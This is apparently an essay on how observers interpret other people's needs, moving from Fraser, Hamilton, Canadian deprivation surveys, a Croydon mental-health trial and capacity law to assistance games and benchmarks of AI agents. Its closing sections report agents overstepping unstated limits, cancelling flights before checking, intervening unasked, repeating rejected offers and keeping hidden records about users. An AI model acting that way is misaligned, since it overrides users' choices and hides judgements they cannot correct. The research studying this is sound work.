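Doyal and Gough's procedure assumes that experts and residents are discussing the same need. In *Unruly Practices* (1989), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that much of the politics of need is a struggle over what the need is. Nearly everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter, but they disagree about whether this means permission to sleep undisturbed beside a warm air vent, a bed for the night or a permanent home. Those who agree that it means a permanent home may still disagree about whether people need rent subsidies, better wages or more public housing to get one.

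Before any of this, people have to establish that the need is a public matter. Fraser's main example is violence against women at home, which officials long treated as a private problem. In the 1970s, feminists argued that the violence resulted from men's power over women, and that many women could not leave because they had no money and nowhere to live. Activists set up shelters where women who had been beaten supported one another, and some residents became organisers. Opponents wanted to leave the matter to families.

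The shelters then won public funding, which brought in professional social workers and administrators. Women who had been fellow campaigners became clients. Staff talked less about wages, housing and men's power, and more about each woman's self-esteem and why she had stayed. In Fraser's account, welfare agencies often recast political claims this way, as individuals' legal, administrative or therapeutic problems.

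Therapy may well have helped some of these women, and public money presumably paid for beds that volunteers could not have provided. But suppose Carol leaves a shelter with her self-esteem restored and goes back to her husband because she can't pay rent. The agency can record that her need for counselling was met, but its records have no place for her own claim that she needed somewhere to live. Like the manager who counts how often Ruth opens an app, the agency has found something it can measure, but it has also substituted this for what Carol said she needed.

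Fraser argues that some interpretations of a need are better than others. She judges them partly by how they came about, and prefers those that emerge from discussion in which people take part as equals. She also asks whether acting on an interpretation would put some groups at a disadvantage, because a fair discussion can still end in a decision that harms a minority.

### Assemblies, counsellors and a vote every ten years

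The political theorist Lawrence Hamilton goes further than Fraser in describing institutions for such discussions. In *Human Needs and Political Judgment*, he distinguishes vital needs, such as water and shelter, from agency needs, such as recognition and freedom, and from the particular needs people feel in daily life. He uses one particular need, the need for a car, to show why asking people what they need is only a start. As more people buy cars, governments move money from public transport to motorways, until someone who never wanted a car can't get to work without one. Her need is now real, so Marcuse's label "false" doesn't fit it, but earlier decisions created it and later ones could remove it.

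Hamilton therefore wants citizens to assess the institutions that produce their needs as well as the needs themselves. He proposes three institutions for this:

- *District assemblies.* Once a year, citizens state and discuss their needs locally. Municipal representatives, chosen by lot, then decide how the municipality should respond.
- *Counsellors.* Each assembly elects one person for two years to advise the national parliament. Counsellors can't belong to a party or serve two terms in a row, and can't hold municipal or national office for five years before or after their term.
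- *A national vote every ten years.* Citizens spend a month evaluating larger questions, such as transport policy and property ownership, and parliament revises the constitution accordingly.

A frequent and detailed census would give everyone the same facts to argue from, and the state would have to put vital needs first.

Hamilton says that individuals always have the final word on their own true interests, but also that the state must settle disagreements that persist. These views are compatible because they concern different questions. Marta has the final word on whether she needs a bus to the hospital. But if her neighbours need the money for a school, someone has to decide which to fund, and she may lose even if nobody claims to know her needs better than she does. Unlike someone living under Soviet planners, she can argue her case again next year.

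Hamilton predicts that people will become more interested in one another's needs, and more willing to experiment, once they see that their decisions have consequences. Whether this happens depends on who comes to the meetings. In the 2023 Canadian survey, 44.5% of single parents were deprived, a higher share than in any other type of household, and someone caring for children alone will find it harder than most to spend an evening at an assembly.

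### What happened when researchers asked the public

Notten and colleagues tried a much simpler procedure than Hamilton's. Before measuring deprivation, they asked 2,000 Canadians which of 19 items people need for a decent standard of living. Sixteen items won a majority in the whole sample, and also among people with low incomes, recent immigrants, racialised people and Indigenous people. For those items, it made no difference whose votes the researchers counted. The remaining three were all social:

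| Share calling the item necessary | Everyone | Income under $30,000 | Recent immigrants | Indigenous people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in special events important to one's own ethnic, cultural or religious group | 46% | 51% | 62% | 70% |
| Buying small gifts for family or friends once a year | 43% | 55% | 50% | 57% |
| Having family or friends round once a month | 40% | 50% | 55% | 53% |

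Under the usual majority rule, all three should have failed. The researchers passed them because they gave more weight to the views of people at higher risk of poverty, who were more likely to know what going without is like. This is a reasonable argument, but the vote could not settle whose opinion should count for more, so the researchers decided. The samples were also small, with only 102 Indigenous people and 89 recent immigrants, so the percentages for these groups could easily be off by ten percentage points.

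Another argument for a generous list is that the second survey counts people as deprived of an item only if they lack it because they can't afford it. Someone who has no interest in special events won't count as deprived even if the list includes them, but someone who badly misses them can't be counted if the list leaves them out. Wrongly leaving an item out therefore seems worse than wrongly including it, although a long list of luxuries would make the poverty rate meaningless.

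Gifts and a reworded version of the special events item stayed in the final index of 11 items. Policy Options describes all 11 as things that most people consider necessary, but that was not true of gifts, or of special events as first worded. When Notten and colleagues removed either item from a longer version of the index, the deprivation rate fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. The dispute over whose votes to count therefore changed which needs the index covers, but had little effect on how many people it counted as deprived.

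The people who write the list also have power over the result, because the public can vote only on the items it includes. Special events were on it only because the researchers added them after consulting an advisory committee, whose members included specialists in Indigenous policy and people with experience of poverty. Having friends round passed the same relaxed test as gifts, but the researchers dropped it when they shortened the list. The index therefore records whether Ruth could afford to buy her friends presents, but not whether she could afford to have them round for dinner.

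In Britain, surveys using Mack and Lansley's method found that the share of people in poverty rose from 14% in 1983 to about a third in 2012. Dunn and Saunders (2022), in *‘The Rise of Mass Poverty’?*, argue that changes to the list of items the public was asked about helped cause this rise, since people's views about what was necessary had stayed fairly stable.

People who never see the survey have no influence on its results. Notten and colleagues recruited people online, in English and French. They found less deprivation among recent immigrants (21.5%) than among other adults (25.5%). This contradicts earlier Canadian research, and they suspect that the immigrants who answered were not typical.

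Some critics would change how the votes count. Bradshaw and two colleagues proposed replacing the majority rule with a proportional index. This would still count an item that 46% of people call necessary, but give it less weight than one that 90% call necessary. *Are we all agreed?*, a study of these surveys in the UK, questions whether a majority of separate answers amounts to a consensus, and calls for more deliberative methods, in which people talk before they decide. In a discussion, a man who thinks that special events are a luxury can hear why someone else can't do without them, and may change his mind.

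But somebody still has to choose who takes part. Indigenous people make up between 4% and 5% of Canadian adults, so a group of 20 that mirrored the population would include about one. That person would have to persuade the other 19 without help, unless the organisers had already decided to give Indigenous people more than a proportional share of the seats.

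## What should an observer do when the person disagrees?

A government has to settle whose view of a need will count, because it has only one budget to spend. Ruth and her brother can take their time, check some facts and try things out. A sensible procedure for them has five steps:

1. Work out which claim is in dispute.
2. Offer the inference as a question.
3. Look for facts that would defeat either account.
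4. Change something and see what happens.
5. Weigh the cost of each error before acting.

### The procedure, applied to Ruth

When Ruth says "I'm lonely," she contradicts only one of the brother's four claims, the one about her experience. He has to find out whether she also rejects his claims about the need, the aim of the messages, or their effect.

The question "Are you messaging people because you'd like more company?" invites a polite yes. The observer would learn more by giving his evidence and letting Ruth explain it: "You're on your phone most evenings, so I assumed you had plenty of company. What are the messages about?" Suppose Ruth answers that she writes for company and it helps a little, but she would be less lonely if she saw people in person. They now agree that she needs company and that she sends the messages to get it, but they still disagree about whether the messages supply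 enough. Neither of them can settle that by introspection or by watching.

Each of them can then name a fact that would change their mind. The brother might concede if Ruth's friends mostly reply with a word or two, or if her mood lifts for days after a visit. Ruth might doubt her explanation if she was just as lonely last summer, when a friend stayed for a fortnight, or if the loneliness began when she started a new medicine. They should name these facts before looking at the message history or the diary, because afterwards it is easy to explain away whatever they find.

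If the records don't settle the disagreement, Ruth can try an experiment. For six weeks she messages as usual, but every second week she also has dinner with a friend twice. Each night she rates her loneliness from 0 to 10. Suppose the averages are 7, 6 and 7 in the ordinary weeks and 4, 5 and 4 in the weeks with dinners. That is fair evidence that the messages were not enough and that seeing people helps. It isn't proof, because Ruth expected the dinners to help and six weeks is short. If the ratings had stayed near 7 throughout, she would still have been lonely, but she and her brother would have had reason to consider other causes, such as depression or the lack of one close friend.

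How sure the brother needs to be before he acts depends on what he plans to do. If an action would fully solve the problem when the need is real, it is worth taking when:

probability that the need is real > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of leaving a real need unmet)

Suppose that, on a scale Ruth finds reasonable, leaving her lonely would do 9 units of harm and an unwanted dinner invitation would do 1. He should invite her if there is more than a 10% chance that she needs the company. Persuading her to give up her flat and move in with him might do 36 units of harm if it were unnecessary, so he would need to be more than 80% sure. Even if he were 99% sure, he could only try to persuade her, because where she lives is her decision.

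### Is it enough to share both views?

A simpler approach is to tell each side what the other thinks and hope that they resolve their disagreements themselves. Slade, McCrone and colleagues (2006), in *Use of standardised outcome measures in adult mental health services*, tested a similar approach in Croydon, south London. They recruited 160 patients of community mental health teams and paired each with the staff member who worked with them most closely, then randomly assigned 101 patients to the new procedure and 59 to their usual care.

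Every month, patients and staff in the first group separately filled in questionnaires, including the Camberwell needs assessment. Every three months, both received the same feedback by post, with coloured charts showing changes over time and highlighting where patients and staff disagreed. Slade and colleagues expected people to notice the gap between the care they had and the care they wanted, change what they did, and so improve the patients' lives.

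After seven months, patients who had received the feedback reported 3.96 unmet needs on average, against 4.10 in the control group. Their quality of life was 4.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.20. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. However, the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, which the researchers had defined beforehand as a reduction of one unmet need. The results were compatible with anything from 1.5 fewer unmet needs to 1.2 more.

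The participants' answers suggest where the plan broke down:

| Did the feedback lead you to... | Staff | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the care? | 82% | 64% |
| Discuss the care with the other person? | 51% | 31% |
| Change your behaviour towards the other person? | 41% | 16% |

Most people thought about the feedback, but only about half the staff and a third of the patients said they had discussed it. An audit of written care plans found no more planned care, assessments or referrals than in the control group. Slade and colleagues suggest that feedback every three months may have come too late, and that staff needed more specific advice about what to do. Staff turnover was high, so 29 of the 101 patients had a different worker by the end. The share of staff returning their questionnaires fell from 78% in the second month to 58% in the sixth.

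The trial did find a difference in hospital care. Patients in the feedback group averaged 0.13 psychiatric admissions in the last six months, against 0.33 in the control group. The services they used cost £2,586 less per person, while the procedure cost about £400. According to the main table, the feedback group averaged 3.5 days in hospital and the control group 16.4. However, the text of the article gives 10.0 days for the controls, and with that figure the difference could be due to chance. The analysis included only 49 control patients, so a few long stays could account for much of the gap.

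Staff who regularly received information about a patient may have noticed a relapse sooner and helped before the patient needed to go into hospital. Or they may have felt confident enough not to admit some patients they would otherwise have admitted, which saves money but isn't necessarily better for the patients. Admissions were a secondary outcome, so another trial would have to confirm the result.

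Slade and colleagues' procedure resembles the first steps of the procedure for Ruth, but doesn't include the experiment. The disappointing result suggests that an observer who sends someone a chart of where they disagree and then carries on as before should not expect much to change. It doesn't show that talking about disagreements is useless, because many of the pairs never talked.

### What the law requires

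If the disagreement persists, the law determines who decides. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that an adult has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. Anyone who thinks otherwise has to establish that the person lacks it. Before concluding that someone cannot decide, they must take "all practicable steps" to help the person do so. The official notes on the Act give examples, such as finding a place where the person is comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views.

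The Act also forbids observers to treat someone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Omar's doctor therefore can't conclude that Omar lacks capacity just because refusing dialysis seems foolish. The doctor may take the refusal as a reason to check that Omar understands he will die without treatment. If Omar understands this and can weigh it against the burdens of dialysis, the doctor must accept his refusal.

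If a person lacks capacity, others must act in the person's "best interests". They have to consider the person's wishes, feelings and values, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. They can still reach a conclusion the person would have rejected.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires safeguards that respect "the rights, will and preferences of the person" (text published by the International Disability Alliance). The UN committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that this rules out decisions based on best interests. Under a correction to the committee's guidance (United Nations, 2018), a system counts as "substitute decision-making" if, for example, it removes someone's legal capacity, even for a single decision, or bases decisions on their supposed objective interests instead of their own will. The committee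 wants governments to replace all such systems with support for people to make their own decisions. In 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship, according to a collection of its recommendations by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

If Omar becomes too confused to discuss his treatment, the two standards can lead to different decisions. Suppose he once told his daughter that he would rather die than live on dialysis, but never formally refused it. Under the English Act, his doctors must give weight to what he said, but they could still decide that dialysis is in his best interests. Under the committee's standard, they would have to ask what he would want, and his remark to his daughter might be enough to decide against dialysis.

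Supporters of the committee's view fear that "best interests" lets observers substitute their own values for the person's, including mistaken beliefs about how bad it is to be disabled. Critics point to people whose wishes are unclear, contradictory or influenced by somebody else. Omar might pull out the needle every time a nurse inserts it, yet ask each morning when his treatment starts. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to act on, and that person has power over him even if the decision is called an interpretation of his will. In several cases, courts have disputed the committee's claim that the convention requires an end to all substitute decisions.

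### People who cannot report at all

When nobody can establish a person's wishes "after significant efforts", the committee's rule is to use the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences, as worded in the Atlas of Torture database. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, points out that the committee gave little guidance on what this means. He warns against assuming that the best interpretation is simply the one that most accurately represents the person's will. Omar may have no settled wish for an interpreter to discover, so the interpreter has to justify the choice on other grounds.

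The significant efforts come first because observers can easily assume that someone who has no way to answer has nothing to say. People with locked-in syndrome can look unconscious until somebody notices that they move their eyes in answer to questions. A person who can't speak may be able to choose between two pictures or turn towards one of two people.

When none of this works, observers can still test their guesses. Suppose Grace, who has a profound intellectual disability and uses no words, cries most afternoons in the day room of her care home. Her care worker thinks she needs company, and her mother thinks the noise upsets her. After a doctor has looked for causes of pain, such as a bad tooth, they can vary noise and company separately:

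| | With her mother | On her own |
|---|---|---|
| **Noisy room** | Crying continues if the problem is noise, and stops if it is a lack of company | Crying continues on either view |
| **Quiet room** | Crying stops on either view | Crying stops if the problem is noise, and continues if it is a lack of company |

Only two of the four situations would help distinguish between the explanations, and an ordinary afternoon in the day room isn't clearly one of them. Grace's mother and care worker should try each of the two situations several times, with someone who doesn't know their explanations recording the crying. Some doubt would remain, because a person may stop crying from exhaustion.

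Observers have even less evidence when a patient is unconscious, so they have to rely on what is known to harm people in that condition and on what the patient valued before. Both relatives and clinicians are worth asking, because in the Seattle intensive care study the two groups agreed about which needs were present no more often than expected by chance.

### When a machine gains by asking

A machine that serves people faces the brother's problem many times a day. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this problem as what is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with an estimate of how likely each possibility is. It can earn more reward by learning what the human wants,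 so it has a reason to find out more without being specifically programmed to do so.

An invented example shows when asking is worthwhile. An agent manages Ruth's calendar and could invite friends to dinner on Friday. The dinner is worth 10 to her if she wants company and −20 if she doesn't. Asking her first interrupts her, which counts as −1. If the agent asks, it sends the invitations only if she says yes.

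| Expected value to Ruth | Agent 70% sure she wants company | Agent 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Invite without asking | 1 | 9.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 6 | 8.8 |

If the agent is 70% sure it is right, asking Ruth is by far the best choice. At 98%, the question is no longer worth the interruption. That is reasonable if the agent is right 98% of the time, but if it is overconfident and the true figure is 70%, it will skip the question when Ruth most needs it to ask. Ding and colleagues found that models often infer from supportive messages that the person felt supported, so this kind of overconfidence is a realistic worry.

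The human, too, has a reason to help the robot learn. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would infer a strong preference from this and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her should therefore sometimes act differently from how she would in private, and a machine that assumes she is acting as she would in private will misread her.

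### Where the result fails

The robot gains by asking because the human knows the answer. Ruth knows whether she wants dinner on Friday, but she may not know whether isolation is harming her in ways she can't feel. If a machine asks her about that, she could give an honest but wrong answer.

People are also still finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options of unknown value, while a robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them. Suppose an evening at home is always worth 5 to Ruth, and a dinner club would be worth 8 on average, but her first evening there is worth only 3, so she goes back to staying at home. A robot that assumes she knows her own preferences, and arranges whatever she has chosen most often, will never get her back to the club. Chan and colleagues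 proved that a person and robot like this can keep choosing the worse option forever.

They also proved that the robot can do better by making sure every option gets another try from time to time, as long as the person most often picks whatever has gone best so far. In their model, the robot does this by overriding her request. A personal agent could instead suggest the dinner club again and leave the choice to Ruth, but she might then refuse the evening that would have changed her mind.

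A person who chooses poorly on her own can be easier to help than one who chooses well. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one will do rather poorly alone. But a robot that knows this rule can tell from her choices how each one turned out, and when results are either good or bad, it can do as well as the best possible learner. Ruth could give an agent the same information by telling it each night whether she had enjoyed herself.

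A robot that learns only from actions can even leave the person unable to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from blocks. At one point, someone who wants shape A must put the next block at the side, while someone who wants shape B can put it at the side or on top. If the robot begins with probability *b* that she wants A, then after seeing her put a block at the side, its new probability can be at most:

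2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.25, this comes to 0.4, so the robot still treats B as more likely and completes B. Putting the block on top would also lead to B. A person who wants A therefore has no move that will get it, and the same is true whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to send a message. Someone who wanted B could have shown this by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. In everyday life, it would be simpler to let the person say that she wants the other one.

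The theory has other limits. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people with different aims, some of them may gain by misleading it about what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change, but only in a sequence fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a human and a machine each have information the other lacks, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less.

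### Do models ask before acting?

A language model may not behave like the ideal robot, so researchers have tested whether models ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and office tasks with some information missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

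That is too late for some questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information themselves at different points in the work. Agents that learned the true goal after 10% of the work solved 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, almost as many as agents that knew it from the start (80%). Those that learned it after 70% of the work solved 39%, about the same as agents that never learned it. Information about which data to use still helped until about halfway through.

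Newer models have similar trouble, particularly with what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in 20,160 trials using four kinds of agent software. When the instructions were complete, agents kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions left out what the agent was not allowed to do, agents finished the work about as often, but kept to the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs. The agents had never seen those rules, but they could have asked about them. In three of the four kinds of software, they asked a question in only about a tenth of the runs with incomplete instructions.

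An observer who asks a person for facts still needs to ask for permission, and *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of personal agents, scores the two kinds of question separately. Asking Ruth "Which Friday suits you?" assumes that she wants the dinner, so the observer should also ask "Shall I invite them?", which lets her say that she doesn't.

An agent also has to notice when it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, an agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether the passenger could get another one, and reported the problem only afterwards.

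Telling models to ask more questions is at best a partial solution. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking questions that bring out the missing information.

### Agents that act unprompted

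All these agents had at least received a request. A proactive agent watches someone's email, calendar and messages, infers a need, and starts work on it unasked. It can get the need wrong, as Ruth's brother did, and then act on the mistake before the person can disagree.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in simulated personal environments with invented users. For example, a calendar entry about a trip might justify reminding the user to buy supplies, but not buying them on the user's behalf. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted acceptably 72.88% of the time. Of all the rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far. A model can avoid missing any need by constantly intervening, but Qwen3.8-27B almost never held back and only 55% of its responses were acceptable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests in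 which the right response is to stay silent because there is no good reason to interrupt.

The annotators in Pei and colleagues' study were observers, judging what an invented person would accept. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people how they themselves would react to such help. Their trust fell sharply after an agent went further than they wanted just once, even when the work was correct, and it did not always recover when the agent returned to the behaviour they preferred. Language models judging the same kind of behaviour mostly missed this loss of trust, and gave high trust scores to agents that did the work well. A company that used a model to estimate its users' trust could therefore overlook the damage. The study was small, and participants responded to scenarios, so it doesn't show how people would react after months with a real agent.

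How an observer responds to a refusal matters as much as the first attempt. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants that act on their own initiative, found that after the same "no", one agent might pause briefly and try again while another permanently changes what it suggests. The assistant GAIA relies on a written instruction telling its model not to repeat a rejected offer, so a user's "no" has no effect if the model doesn't follow that instruction. Some companions record the refusal in a file about the relationship, which can continue to affect how they treat the user. The study found no code that would show the user this file.

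Suppose Ruth tells such an agent to stop arranging dinners because she has a cold, and it records that she avoids people when she is low. She heard her brother's judgement about her, but she never hears this new one, so she cannot tell the agent that it is wrong.
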